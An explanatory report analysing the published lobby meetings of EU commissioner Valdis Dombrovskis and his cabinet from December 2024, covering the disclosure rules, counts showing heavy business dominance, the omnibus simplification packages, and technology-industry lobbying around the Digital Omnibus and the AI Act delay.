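# Valdis Dombrovskis's published meetings with lobbyists as EU simplification commissioner, from December 2024

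## Dombrovskis's role and the rules for publishing meetings

Valdis Dombrovskis, a Latvian politician, has been European Commissioner for Economy and Productivity and for Implementation and Simplification since 1 December 2024. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes almost all EU laws, which the European Parliament and the Council, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, then amend and adopt. As commissioner for implementation and simplification, Dombrovskis coordinates the Commission's drive to cut the paperwork and legal duties that EU law places on companies. Any company that objects to an EU law therefore has a reason to seek a meeting with him or his cabinet, which is his personal office of political advisers.

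The Commission publishes the meetings that Dombrovskis and his cabinet hold with interest representatives, the EU's term for organisations and self-employed people that try to influence EU policy, including companies, trade associations, NGOs and consultancies. This meeting register is separate from the Transparency Register, a public database in which interest representatives declare their own budgets, staff and interests. An entry in the meeting register shows that an organisation obtained a meeting. Readers need minutes or other documents to learn what was said, and evidence from outside the register to show that the conversation changed a law. In *New data, more corporate access?*, an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU, Kergueno (2025) likewise cautions that "access does not equal legislative impact".

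### A coordinator among commissioners

Dombrovskis was prime minister of Latvia from 2009 to 2014 and has sat in the Commission ever since, according to the European Commission's official page on him, *Valdis Dombrovskis*. He was a vice-president or executive vice-president in the two previous Commissions. His current title of commissioner understates his position, because he reports directly to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, on simplification. He generally works under an executive vice-president on economic policy. Von der Leyen set out his role in a mission letter on 17 September 2024 (European Commission, 2024).

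Von der Leyen asked him to lead a "stress test" of all EU law, looking for overlaps and contradictions, and to work with the other commissioners on proposals to remove them. She also asked him to introduce reality checks. In these closed consultations, the Commission invites selected organisations to describe how rules work in practice. He also oversees the Commission's standards for preparing new laws, including the checks on how a proposal would affect small firms and competitiveness.

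Other commissioners remain responsible for individual laws. Each has to review the legislation in their own field and hold regular "implementation dialogues" with the people who apply it. Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy, leads on digital policy. She reports to Parliament and the Council on simplifying and enforcing the digital rules, according to the European Commission's *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*. Michael McGrath, the justice commissioner, leads on data protection. Dombrovskis, Virkkunen and McGrath all spoke when the Commission presented its package of changes to digital law on 19 November 2025, according to the Commission's list of speeches.

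A technology company that wants to change the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, can approach at least two commissioners besides Dombrovskis. His register lists only the company's meetings with him, so readers cannot use it to tell how much of the company's lobbying went elsewhere.

### Omnibus packages and the savings target

The main instrument of the simplification drive is the omnibus package, a set of European Commission proposals to amend several existing laws at once, usually within one policy area. The Commission's overview of simplification gives efficiency and coherence as the reasons for this approach.

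The Commission presented twelve omnibus packages between February 2025 and June 2026. The first, Omnibus I, cut back the rules on companies' sustainability reporting and on due diligence, the duty to look for human rights and environmental harm in their supply chains. The seventh, the Digital Omnibus, proposed changes to data, privacy and cybersecurity law and, in a separate proposal, to the AI Act. There were still twelve packages on 4 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €22b red tape cuts as single market focus deepens* (2026). Bonini (2026), in *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027*, listed banking, transport, housing and digital policy as subjects for further packages in 2027.

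By mid-November 2026 the legislators had finished with four of the twelve packages, on sustainability, investment, farm policy and defence. They had passed parts of another four, on mid-sized companies, chemicals, food safety and digital rules. In the digital package, the AI Act changes became law in July 2026, while the proposal on data, privacy and cybersecurity was still under negotiation. The legislators had passed nothing from the packages on environmental law, cars, taxation and energy labels.

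Through this work, the Commission wants to cut companies' recurring administrative costs by €37.5 billion a year before its mandate ends in 2029. That is a 25% cut, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification of EU rules*. The target for small and medium-sized enterprises is higher, at 35%.

Estimates of the Commission's progress depend on what is counted. It credits the twelve omnibuses with savings of €14 billion a year, and the omnibuses together with other simplification measures up to July 2026 with more than €22 billion. *Simplification* (Bonini, 2026) reported in August 2026 that Dombrovskis had given a figure of more than €18 billion in an answer to Parliament. He gave a figure of €17 billion in an interview a month later. The August figure covers savings for companies, which may account for some of the gap with the €22 billion, but does not explain why the September figure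 is lower. Much of the €22 billion is a forecast, because eight of the twelve packages are not yet fully in law, and it assumes that legislators will leave the proposals more or less intact. The Commission's overview nevertheless describes it as savings that its proposals "have resulted in".

### "Simplification does not mean deregulation"

At his confirmation hearing in the European Parliament on 7 November 2024, Dombrovskis told MEPs that "simplification does not mean deregulation" and promised not to compromise the EU's policy goals or its social and environmental standards. Agence Europe's *Regulatory simplification is not a deregulation agenda, says Valdis Dombrovskis* reported that he named data protection among the areas he would start with. The Digital Omnibus followed a year later. Two MEPs, the Dutch Social Democrat Lara Wolters and the French Green Marie Toussaint, said they still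 feared that social and environmental standards would unravel.

In the article *Releasing the handbrake on Europe's growth*, Dombrovskis (2026) argued that overlapping rules raise costs, deter investment and burden small firms most, because they have few people to spare for compliance. He cited an OECD finding that 3.9% of EU employees work in compliance functions and 1.7% in research. He promised a review of all EU law by the end of 2029 and presented the simplification programme as practical rather than ideological.

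Critics reject the distinction he draws. Vauchez (2026), in *Omnibus to Nowhere*, called "omnibus" a code word for deregulation and argued that nobody has shown how the cuts would produce growth. The OECD figures cover how many people do compliance work, but not what the economy would gain if fewer did.

Omnibus I is the best test so far of whether simplification is deregulation. Dombrovskis wrote that it would exempt more than 80% of businesses from complex or excessive reporting requirements. He argues that this protects smaller firms and concentrates due diligence where it makes a difference, and one can hold that view in good faith. But an exemption removes a company's duty rather than simplifying it, so "deregulation" is accurate for that company, whatever happens to the law's overall aims.

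By September 2026, Dombrovskis was complaining that several omnibus proposals were coming out of negotiations practically empty. In a Euractiv interview, *Brüssel drängt auf einen Ansatz „von oben nach unten“*, he gave chemicals, food safety and cars as examples. He said most ministers want simplification, but according to him, specialists in each field write their countries' negotiating positions and want their own area left unchanged. He wants national leaders to impose simplification from above.

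Germany's Friedrich Merz and Belgium's Bart De Wever were among the leaders who had called the Commission's proposals unambitious or cosmetic, while Austria, Italy and eleven other countries argued that the packages were too complex for ministries to handle easily. Dombrovskis also blamed left-wing groups in Parliament for "ideological" resistance. Specialists may object to a cut to protect their own influence or because they know what the rule is for, but his account leaves little room for the second reason.

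If proposals lose their content after they leave the Commission, companies that want to preserve them have good reason to lobby national ministries and MEPs, and Dombrovskis's published meetings will not include those conversations.

### What the Commission has to publish

The European Commission adopted two decisions on lobby meetings on 4 December 2024, three days after Dombrovskis took office. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3081* covers commissioners and their cabinets, and governs his register. *Commission Decision (EU) 2024/3082* extends nearly identical duties to the Commission's managers, from the secretary-general down to heads of unit. Previously, only commissioners, cabinets and directors-general, about 400 people, had to disclose meetings. The Green MEP Daniel Freund estimated that the change added some 1,100 people, as Bion reported for the news agency Agence Europe.

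Commissioners, the advisers in their cabinets and Commission managers may meet organisations whose activities fall within the scope of the Transparency Register only if those organisations have signed up to it. For commissioners and cabinets, this rule comes from their Code of Conduct, which Decision 2024/3081 recalls in its preamble; for managers, it is in the text of Decision 2024/3082. Under the rule, which the Commission calls "conditionality", an organisation that wants a meeting must first put its details in a public database. *Commission adopts new transparency measures* (2024), a notice from the Transparency Register, warned lobbyists that without registration they could not meet anyone from a commissioner down to a head of unit.

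Next comes the question of whether the conversation counts as a meeting. It does if either side arranged it to discuss the making or implementation of EU policy or law. A company cannot escape publication on the ground that the commissioner invited it. Several kinds of contact are exempt, however:

- spontaneous encounters, and purely private or social ones;
- meetings with national governments, most foreign authorities, political parties and churches;
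- formal social dialogue with employers and trade unions;
- certain legal advice, and submissions that answer a direct and specific Commission request for facts, data or expertise.

Appearances at public events also fall outside the decision, on the reasoning that they are public already.

For every meeting that does count, someone must take minutes. The minutes have to set out the main points raised, the positions expressed and any conclusions. Within two weeks of the meeting, the commissioner must publish them in a standard format on his official website, together with an entry that has five fields:

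- the date;
- the location;
- the name of the commissioner or cabinet member;
- the name of the interest representative;
- the subject matter.

The entry need not include the meeting's length or which side requested it. The Commission also used to categorise meetings by policy area, but as Kergueno noted, it dropped that field in 2024. Anyone looking for meetings about the AI Act now has to search the subject lines, and will miss those that an official described in broad terms such as "competitiveness".

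The interest representative named in a meeting record is the organisation. Decision 2024/3081 forbids the Commission to publish the names of the individuals who attend on the organisation's behalf, although it does publish the names of cabinet members. The Commission defended this policy to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, after someone asked who had represented the Tony Blair Institute at a June 2024 meeting with another commissioner's cabinet. The Ombudsman accepted that the Commission could reasonably withhold the names, but suggested that in such cases it ask lobbyists whether they consent to disclosure. The Commission declined, arguing that lobbyists in meetings speak for their organisation, so the public needs to know about the organisation rather than the individual.

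Naming only the organisation makes sense as a record of whose views the Commission heard, but it hides who attended on the organisation's behalf. The entry is the same whether a company sent its chief executive, a junior policy officer or a former Commission official who now works for it.

Decision 2024/3081 replaced the previous decision, from 2014, during Dombrovskis's first month in the role. The old decision ended when the new one entered into force on 6 December 2024, but the new duties applied only from 1 January 2025. Between those dates, the Code of Conduct still required commissioners to publish information about their meetings, although the new duty to publish minutes had not begun.

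Reality checks have much looser rules. An Ombudsman inquiry that found maladministration prompted the Commission to revise its "better regulation" framework, the internal standards for preparing laws. Kergueno, Schmoland and colleagues (2026) object in *By invitation only* that the revision does not require transparency, balance or registration for such targeted consultations. Without those safeguards, the Commission could hear from a narrow group of companies in a reality check and have to disclose less than it would after a single meeting with one of them.

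### Where a technology company would go

Dombrovskis's advisers divide the work by subject, and the European Commission publishes the division. These were the duties most relevant to a technology company on 22 November 2026:

| Cabinet member | Relevant duties |
|---|---|
| Maija Celmina | The Commission's digital policy department (DG CNECT); digital trade; reducing administrative burden, under a heading that includes digitalisation and AI |
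| Nicolò Brignoli | Data protection, consumer and company law; better regulation, impact assessments and public consultations |
| Gabriela Tschirkova | Coordination of reality checks and implementation dialogues; the 25% and 35% burden-reduction targets; competition policy |
| Michael Hager | Head of cabinet; coordination of simplification among the commissioners; relations with von der Leyen's cabinet |

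Celmina is the natural contact on the AI Act, chiefly because of Celmina's link to DG CNECT, Virkkunen's department. Celmina also plans the commissioner's agenda and handles ethics and transparency for the cabinet. A company worried about privacy law would contact Brignoli, and one that wanted a place in a reality check would contact Tschirkova. Hager is the contact for disputes between commissioners that have to go to the president's office. Two other advisers work on simplification more generally. Dorota Denning shares the better-regulation work, and Mirzha de Manuel handles the annual plan for evaluations and simplification packages.

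Each entry in the meeting register names the cabinet member, so this division of work can help a reader interpret a vague subject line. A software company's meeting with Brignoli is more likely to have touched on data protection than the same company's meeting with Tschirkova. This is weak evidence, though, because advisers cover several subjects: Brignoli also handles the digital euro, and Celmina covers Ukraine and transport. The list also describes the cabinet in November 2026, so an adviser who met a company in early 2025 may have had different duties then.

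## How many meetings were published and who attended them

Dombrovskis attended 138 published meetings with interest representatives between November 2024 and February 2026, and his cabinet held another 325 without him, for a total of 463. Together they met 412 different organisations. These figures come from the *Commission Stakeholder Outreach Index*, a ranking of 26 commissioners by EU Matrix, a research company that studies EU decision-making. The count starts a month before the current Commission took office, so a few of the meetings may date from his previous post.

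### Dombrovskis's own share of the meetings

Dombrovskis attended 138 of the 463 meetings, or about 30%. EU Matrix's figure of 38% is his share of a weighted score, not of the meetings.

To calculate the score, EU Matrix starts with the number of full-time-equivalent staff (FTE) that an organisation declares in the Transparency Register. Each contact between an official and an organisation then earns between 1 and 10 points:

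score = 1 + 9 × ln(1 + min(FTE, 50)) / ln(51)

An organisation with one full-time lobbyist gets about 2.6 points, one with ten gets 6.5, and any organisation with 50 or more gets 10. When several organisations attend the same meeting, EU Matrix divides each one's points by the square root of the number present. A meeting with nine organisations of equal size therefore counts three times as much as a meeting with one of them. Organisations get 80% of the usual points for meetings that the cabinet holds without the commissioner.

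That discount explains part of the gap between 30% and 38%. If all meetings were otherwise equal, it would raise Dombrovskis's share to about 35%. The rest must be because the organisations that met him in person had larger lobbying teams on average, or came in bigger groups.

Two other commissioners make useful comparisons: Virkkunen, who leads on digital policy, and Stéphane Séjourné, the executive vice-president for industrial strategy.

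| November 2024 to February 2026 | Dombrovskis | Séjourné | Virkkunen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings with the commissioner present | 138 | 408 | 304 |
| Meetings held by the cabinet alone | 325 | 468 | 433 |
| All meetings | 463 | 876 | 737 |
| Commissioner's share of meetings | 30% | 47% | 41% |
| Commissioner's share of the weighted score | 38% | 61% | 52% |
| Different organisations met | 412 | 940 | 580 |

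Séjourné attended almost three times as many meetings as Dombrovskis, who ranks tenth of the 26 commissioners by number of meetings attended. Dombrovskis rises to fourth on the weighted score, largely because of his cabinet's meetings. EU Matrix says he has the lowest personal share among the ten highest-scoring commissioners, but that depends on the weighting, because in an unweighted count the trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, attended a smaller share of his office's meetings (26%).

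An organisation that approached Dombrovskis's office was therefore more likely to see an adviser than the commissioner, and the adviser was often Nicolò Brignoli. Brignoli attended 189 meetings, 156 of them without Dombrovskis, which is nearly half of all the meetings the cabinet held without him. Only one cabinet member in the whole Commission had a higher count, by one meeting. Gabriela Tschirkova attended 110 meetings. Michael Hager, the head of cabinet, attended 106, 93 of them without the commissioner. Meetings that two advisers attended together are counted for both, so these figures cannot be added up.

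### Business and NGO shares

Companies and professional associations had 84% of the cabinet's meetings and NGOs had 7%, according to an analysis by the news publisher Table.Media. The Good Lobby (2026), a group that campaigns for fairer access to policymakers, reported the figures in February 2026. That leaves 9% for everyone else, such as trade unions and think tanks. The Good Lobby does not give the total number of meetings or make clear whether the percentages include those Dombrovskis attended himself.

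Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, gives a much higher figure. It found that 182 of 184 meetings in 2025, or 99%, were with business, as The Good Lobby (2026) reported in May. The Good Lobby attributes all 184 to Dombrovskis but does not say whether they include his cabinet's meetings or cover every subject.

EU Matrix found only 138 meetings with Dombrovskis present over 16 months that include the whole of 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory's 184 for that year must therefore include some that his cabinet held alone, unless it counted each organisation in a group meeting separately. But 184 is too few to be all of his office's meetings that year, because EU Matrix's total of 463 over the 16 months is equivalent to nearly 350 a year. The gap is wider for Séjourné, for whom Corporate Europe Observatory counted 84 meetings in 2025 and EU Matrix counted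 876 over the longer period.

The most likely explanation is that Corporate Europe Observatory counted only meetings about simplification. That would also explain why it found only two meetings with anyone outside business, whereas Table.Media's 7% implies about two dozen with NGOs in a year. But this is an inference, and without the denominator, the 99% cannot be treated as a share of all Dombrovskis's meetings.

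Transparency International EU covered the longest period, from 1 December 2024 to 1 October 2026. Kergueno and colleagues took their data from Integrity Watch EU, the organisation's searchable database of published lobby meetings. They combined the meetings of Dombrovskis and his cabinet with those of Jörgen Warborn, the Swedish MEP who led Parliament's work on Omnibus I. NGOs accounted for fewer than one in ten of these meetings, and small and medium-sized enterprises and their representatives for less than 4%.

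The total includes Warborn's meetings, so neither figure is exactly Dombrovskis's own, although the NGO share is consistent with Table.Media's 7%. The 4% share for small firms is awkward for the Commission, which justifies the omnibuses largely as relief for them. It probably understates how often Dombrovskis heard about small firms' problems, because general business federations may also raise them, but it is still very low for the group that the policy is supposed to help most. Verstl (2026) reported for the German broadcaster n-tv, in *Transparency kritisiert Einfluss von US-Lobbyisten auf EU-Politiker*, that the Commission disputes Transparency International's criticism.

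### The first three months

Dombrovskis disclosed 12 meetings of his own in his first three months as commissioner, before the Commission proposed Omnibus I in late February 2025. Eight were about simplification, according to Kergueno and colleagues. A third of the 12 were with organisations based outside the EU or representing US business.

A third of 12 is only four meetings, so one more or fewer would have changed the share by about eight percentage points. But American companies were prominent across the Commission too, with more meetings than companies from any other country, ahead of German and French ones, according to the Table.Media analysis that The Good Lobby reported. Airbus, a European company, had the most cabinet meetings of any single company, according to Table.Media's *Lobby contacts* (2026).

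Dombrovskis averaged about four meetings a month with interest representatives in the first three months, before the Commission proposed Omnibus I, and about ten a month over the following year, judging by EU Matrix's total. Most of the meetings he attended himself therefore came too late to affect that proposal, but they could have affected later packages or his position in the negotiations.

More names come from a document request that Paul Schreiber of the campaign group Reclaim Finance sent to the Commission on 17 February 2025. The request, published as AsktheEU's *Commissioners' meeting with industry regarding "Omnibus"*, lists meetings that organisations had with Dombrovskis or his cabinet. They include:

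- manufacturers: Bayer on 2 December and Airbus on 9 December;
- national business federations: France's MEDEF on 6 December, and Germany's BDI on 10 December, 18 December (with its Italian counterpart, Confindustria) and 14 January;
- banks: Santander on 5 December and the French Banking Federation on 15 January;
- a consultancy and a law firm: Global Counsel on 4 December and K&L Gates on 11 December;
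- US business: the US Chamber of Commerce on 27 January and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU (AmCham EU) on 3 February;
- EU-wide federations: the European Trade Union Confederation on 17 December and BusinessEurope, which represents employers, on 11 February.

Schreiber was looking for meetings with industry about the omnibus, so the list cannot show what share of all meetings were with business. It includes a meeting with the European Round Table for Industry, a group of leaders of large companies, which Schreiber dates to 9 July. If that date is right, the meeting took place under the previous Commission, because the request was written in February 2025.

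The list also omits ExxonMobil, perhaps because the Commission had not yet published the entry. The company met Dombrovskis on 5 February 2025, the day before a closed Commission roundtable on Omnibus I. Kergueno and colleagues note that ExxonMobil later said the due diligence law had been "modified because of our advocacy". ExxonMobil was referring to its whole campaign, so the quotation does not show what this meeting contributed.

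Some organisations publish their own accounts of meetings, which can include details that the register omits. AmCham EU's *Meeting with Commissioner Dombrovskis on regulatory simplification* (2025) names the three people who attended for the chamber, including its chair, Liam Benham of Boeing, whereas the register would show only the chamber's name. AmCham EU says that it pressed for urgent simplification through the omnibus at the meeting, and that 84% of its members called regulation their biggest problem in Europe.

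European Family Businesses' *Simplification and Competitiveness* describes a meeting on 4 March about the omnibus, the "28th regime" (an optional set of EU company rules alongside the 27 national ones) and "mid-caps" (companies slightly too large to count as small or medium-sized). The association reports that Dombrovskis supported a mid-cap category and was open to defining it more widely. Both accounts come from organisations that want their members to see them as effective, so they are better evidence of what the lobbyists asked for than of what Dombrovskis agreed to.

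Energy companies also met Brignoli. The European branch of the International Association of Oil & Gas Producers had a meeting on 29 April 2025 under the subject "Simplification", according to a document request by Hoedeman of Corporate Europe Observatory.

TotalEnergies met Brignoli about the omnibus on 11 March. Another request, AsktheEU's *Meeting Minutes*, lists at least six more meetings between TotalEnergies and Commission staff from 11 to 17 March, including ones with the cabinets of Séjourné and the energy commissioner, Dan Jørgensen. The meeting with Séjourné's advisers also covered simplification. Dombrovskis's register lists only one of these seven or more meetings.

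### Whether a broad portfolio explains the imbalance

EU Matrix argues that commissioners with broad regulatory responsibilities naturally attract more lobbyists, and that meeting them helps commissioners base decisions on practical experience. Besides simplification, Dombrovskis deals with the EU's fiscal rules, its recovery fund, the digital euro and financing for European companies, according to the European Commission. Banks would therefore want to meet him even if there were no omnibuses.

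Breadth explains the number of meetings better than it explains the small share that went to NGOs. Table.Media found that companies had 40% of meetings across the Commission, trade associations 29% and NGOs 16%. Business therefore had 69% of the Commission's meetings, compared with 84% in Dombrovskis's cabinet, and the NGO share was more than twice his. Trindade Pereira (2025), in *Who has the Commission had meetings with since the beginning of new mandate?*, found almost the same mix in Transparency International EU's data. Of 5,813 Commission meetings up to 7 April 2025, companies had nearly 37%, trade and business associations almost 30% and NGOs 16%.

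An average across the whole Commission is a demanding standard, though, because it includes commissioners whose work interests few companies. Séjourné, whose portfolio is industry, is a fairer comparison. All 84 of his meetings in Corporate Europe Observatory's count were with business, which makes him slightly more one-sided than Dombrovskis. The 13 commissioners in that count had 84% of their meetings with business and 7.8% with civil society. (This 84% is a different statistic from Table.Media's figure for Dombrovskis's cabinet.)

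Pacheco (2026) reported for Euronews that Corporate Europe Observatory also found heavy industry dominated lobbying on the Clean Industrial Deal, the Commission's plan to cut the sector's pollution, with more than 750 meetings in a year. Dombrovskis is therefore not unusual among commissioners who deal mainly with industry, although the share of his meetings that were with business is about 15 percentage points above the average in both Table.Media's and Corporate Europe Observatory's counts.

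The breadth of Dombrovskis's portfolio does least to explain why business dominated the meetings on simplification. A bank has more reason than an environmental group to discuss the digital euro, but rules on supply chains or personal data exist to protect workers, residents and consumers, and the groups that represent them have as much at stake as companies do when those rules are cut. If the 184 meetings counted by Corporate Europe Observatory were indeed about simplification, business dominated more heavily on that subject than on any other.

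The European Commission also consults more widely through implementation dialogues. According to its *Implementation Dialogues*, these events bring in civil society and NGOs as well as national, regional and local authorities. The Good Lobby reports Corporate Europe Observatory's calculation that business made up 71.1% of the participants and civil society 11.3%. The dialogues were therefore somewhat more mixed than Dombrovskis's meetings, but business still outnumbered civil society by about six to one.

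NGOs may also have asked for fewer meetings with Dombrovskis. The largest ones do lobby the Commission actively. Trindade Pereira reported that by April 2025 the European consumer organisation BEUC had held 28 meetings across the Commission and the European Environmental Bureau 25, compared with 29 for BusinessEurope. But these NGOs may have concentrated on the commissioners for consumer and environmental policy. The documents released to Schreiber include meeting requests from Global Counsel and the French Banking Federation, so at least some business groups approached Dombrovskis's office first. The meeting register doesn't record how many requests his office received from each kind of organisation or how many it turned down, so one cannot tell from it whether the office favoured business or simply received more requests from it.

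## Technology companies, the Digital Omnibus and the AI Act delay

The Digital Omnibus reopened the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, both of which matter greatly to technology companies. The technology meetings with the clearest public record in this period were with other commissioners, especially Virkkunen and McGrath, even though Dombrovskis coordinates simplification and his office was an obvious place to lobby on the omnibus.

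### What the Commission proposed and what became law

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, whose providers must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. The two main groups are sensitive uses that the act lists, such as software that screens job applicants, and AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as machinery and medical devices.

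On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed to postpone the duties for both groups. The duties would take effect some months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and other support were ready, and no later than a fixed date.

| High-risk group | Original start | Latest start under the proposal | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as recruitment | August 2026 | December 2027 | 16 months |
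| AI in regulated products | August 2027 | August 2028 | 12 months |

Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement on the AI proposal on 7 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation. The changes became law in July, just before the first duties for high-risk AI systems were due to start. The legislators were still negotiating the separate data and privacy proposal in mid-November.

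### Technology companies and Dombrovskis's office

LobbyFacts' *Microsoft Corporation*, which reproduces the Commission's published entries, lists 221 meetings with the company since late 2014. Eight took place between October 2024 and mid-February 2025, a period that includes the first weeks of Dombrovskis's term. Two of these were with Virkkunen and none were with Dombrovskis or his advisers. This copy of the page dates from 4 March 2025, more than eight months before the Commission presented the Digital Omnibus, so it cannot show whether Microsoft approached his office while the Commission was preparing the package.

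Schreiber's list of 17 meetings with Dombrovskis or his cabinet, mostly from the same winter, does not include a technology company or digital trade association either. But he was looking for lobbying on Omnibus I and would have had little reason to include a meeting about AI. His AsktheEU request does list two online platforms, Booking.com and the delivery company Wolt, among the organisations that met Séjourné's office in February 2025.

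Dombrovskis's team already knew Microsoft from his previous post, in which he was responsible for trade. LobbyFacts records these meetings in 2024:

| Date | Officials | Subject as logged |
|---|---|---|
| 2 July | Michael Hager, Elina Melngaile | EU-US cooperation under the Trade and Technology Council, Microsoft's support for Ukraine and the fight against disinformation |
| 2 July | Michael Hager | The EU's competitiveness and the transatlantic relationship |
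| 16 September | Gints Freimanis, Kevin Keary, Elina Melngaile | Deepfakes and misinformation |

The two July entries may describe the same meeting, because LobbyFacts warns that it sometimes lists a meeting twice after the Commission edits the entry.

Hager's contacts with the industry go back further. LobbyFacts' *ITI*, which covers the Information Technology Industry Council, a US-based association of technology companies, lists five meetings with Hager between 2015 and 2018, when Hager worked for another commissioner, Günther Oettinger. The subjects included data protection, online platforms and the digital single market. Dombrovskis met ITI in February 2021 to discuss transatlantic and digital trade. The log has no entries from his current term, but the copy is from February 2025 and would not include later meetings. These older meetings show that technology lobbyists knew whom to contact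 in Dombrovskis's office, but they are not evidence of lobbying on the Digital Omnibus.

A technology company can also reach Dombrovskis through a general business federation. In its Transparency Register entry, Microsoft lists AmCham EU, BusinessEurope and the US Chamber of Commerce among the organisations it belongs to, partners with or sponsors. All three met Dombrovskis or his cabinet in January and February 2025. Someone searching his published meetings for "Microsoft" would miss these, although nothing public shows that the federations used them to raise Microsoft's concerns about AI or privacy.

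Name searches can also miss meetings logged under the wrong name. Alexander Fanta, a journalist at the investigative outlet Follow the Money, noticed that the Commission had logged a meeting between Meta and the cabinet of another commissioner, Raffaele Fitto, under REC Solar EMEA, a solar company. The meeting took place on 6 November 2025, less than two weeks before the Digital Omnibus came out.

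### Whether Virkkunen's office was the main route

Technology lobbying in the early records is less concentrated on Virkkunen than one would expect. The table combines Microsoft's log with the meetings that Hoedeman listed in a request for documents from McGrath's cabinet. All the meetings took place in early 2025.

| Date | Company | Office | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Microsoft and others | Virkkunen | EU tech agenda |
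| 29 January | IBM | McGrath | AI, data protection, Digital Fairness Act |
| 29 January | Meta | McGrath | European competitiveness, priorities for 2025 |
| 11 February | Amazon | McGrath | Consumer protection |
| 15 February | Microsoft and others | Virkkunen | Transatlantic and global cooperation on tech |
| 18 February | Apple | McGrath | Digital Markets Act, consumer protection, data protection |
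| 4 March | Microsoft | McGrath | Data protection, the role of AI, competitiveness and simplification |

The table overstates McGrath's share because Hoedeman asked only about McGrath and Microsoft's log covers only one company. But the Irish Times' *Is Michael McGrath the EU's Big Tech whisperer?* (2026) made a broader comparison and also found that McGrath had held slightly more meetings than Virkkunen with executives of large US technology and AI companies.

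This is partly because McGrath is responsible for the GDPR and is drafting the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that would cover addictive design on social media. But companies also took him complaints about matters that other commissioners handle. According to minutes of his trip to Silicon Valley in April 2026, Apple and Meta used their meetings with him to criticise digital rules in Virkkunen's remit. Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, had told senior Irish government figures that McGrath was the only person in the Commission from whom Meta could get "traction".

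Kaplan complained to McGrath at Davos about EU rules on replaceable batteries, which will affect Meta's smart glasses. In an email exchange in January 2026, Kaplan thanked him for being willing to pass the concerns on to the Commission's environment department, and McGrath asked for a note on the issue. The emails do not show whether McGrath forwarded it or whether the department changed anything, but Meta clearly saw him as a useful way to reach the department, even though he has no responsibility for batteries. A company could approach Dombrovskis in the same way, with the added advantage that simplifying other commissioners' laws is part of his job.

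Technology companies also had access to the Commission through its trade portfolio. Fanta asked for documents on meetings that Šefčovič, the trade commissioner, or his cabinet held with Meta in September 2025, Amazon in October, and Apple and Amazon in Davos in January 2026. The September and October meetings took place in the ten weeks before the Digital Omnibus, while the US government was also pressing the EU over its digital rules.

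Virkkunen's office was therefore one of several main lobbying routes for the large American companies, and probably not the one their executives used most. The Irish Times comparison leaves out the civil servants in her department who work on the AI Act, as well as European companies and trade associations, which may have focused their lobbying on her. The Irish Times' *The European Commission does not want you to read this article* (2026) reported that her officials at first resisted releasing what Meta, Amazon and Google had written to her.

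Technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission in the first half of 2025, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. The industry spends €151 million a year lobbying the EU institutions, up from €113 million in 2023.

### The overlap with industry's requests

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for lobbying transparency, published an article-by-article comparison of the Digital Omnibus with the lobbying positions of large technology companies and their associations. According to Business and Human Rights Centre's summary, *EU Digital Omnibus reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, the two groups concluded that the Commission had adopted key industry messages.

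One of their examples concerns the personal data that companies use to train AI. Under the GDPR, a company needs a legal basis for using such data, such as people's consent or its own "legitimate interest". To rely on legitimate interest, it must have a genuine purpose, need the data to achieve it, and show that the rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. An AI developer that relies on legitimate interest can start training on millions of people's posts without first asking each of them for consent, though it must then deal with objections.

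The Commission proposed to write into the GDPR that developing and operating AI can count as a legitimate interest. Two trade associations, CCIA Europe and DIGITALEUROPE, had asked for legal certainty about using this basis for AI training. On 18 November 2025, the day before the Commission presented the package, Amazon told the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) that it would welcome changes to the GDPR "to facilitate AI training", according to minutes published by the EDPS (2026).

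Amazon's meeting is evidence of what the company wanted, but it came too late to have shaped the proposal, and the supervisor does not draft EU law. The associations' papers came earlier and went to the Commission, which wrote the text, so they could have had an effect. The overlap between the papers and the proposal shows by itself only that the Commission proposed something the industry had requested, which it might have done anyway. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, had already accepted in December 2024 that legitimate interest could justify AI training in some cases. An official turning that opinion into law could have written much the same article without reading a lobbying paper.

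A comparison of this kind also needs to count the requests the Commission did not grant, because large associations ask for dozens of changes and some will match almost any proposal to loosen the rules. The share of the industry's requests that the Commission granted, compared with the share for consumer and privacy groups, would be more informative. Stronger evidence would be an earlier draft that changed after a company sent in its wording, or an internal note that gave the company's argument as the reason for a change. Even that would not show whether Dombrovskis was involved.

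Companies had frequent access to the Commission and made specific requests, and the proposal then met some of the important ones. It is reasonable to think that lobbying influenced the package as a whole, but much less certain that it changed any particular article or that any particular meeting made a difference.

The Business and Human Rights Centre, which asks companies to answer allegations against them, invited Google, Meta, Microsoft, CCIA, DIGITALEUROPE and others to reply, according to its page *EU NGOs accuse technology companies and associations of lobbying the EU*. Microsoft did not reply, according to the centre's *Microsoft did not respond*.

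Industry groups complain that the simplification does not go far enough. FEDMA's *Keep the Digital Omnibus true to its promise* (June 2026) urged the Council to let companies train AI on the basis of legitimate interest, seven months after the Commission had proposed this change. The paper also welcomed the removal of a plan for people to set their cookie preferences once, in the browser, because the plan would have given "a handful of gatekeeper browsers" more power. Google and Apple make the leading browsers, so technology companies do not always share the same interests. A clause that advertisers dislike may suit a larger company, so a decision either way can match some industry paper.

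### Other explanations for the delay

The Commission's main justification for postponing the high-risk duties was that the technical standards were not ready. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are writing them. A company that follows such a standard can presume it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Without one, it has to work out for itself what, for example, adequate human oversight means, and may have to redo the work later.

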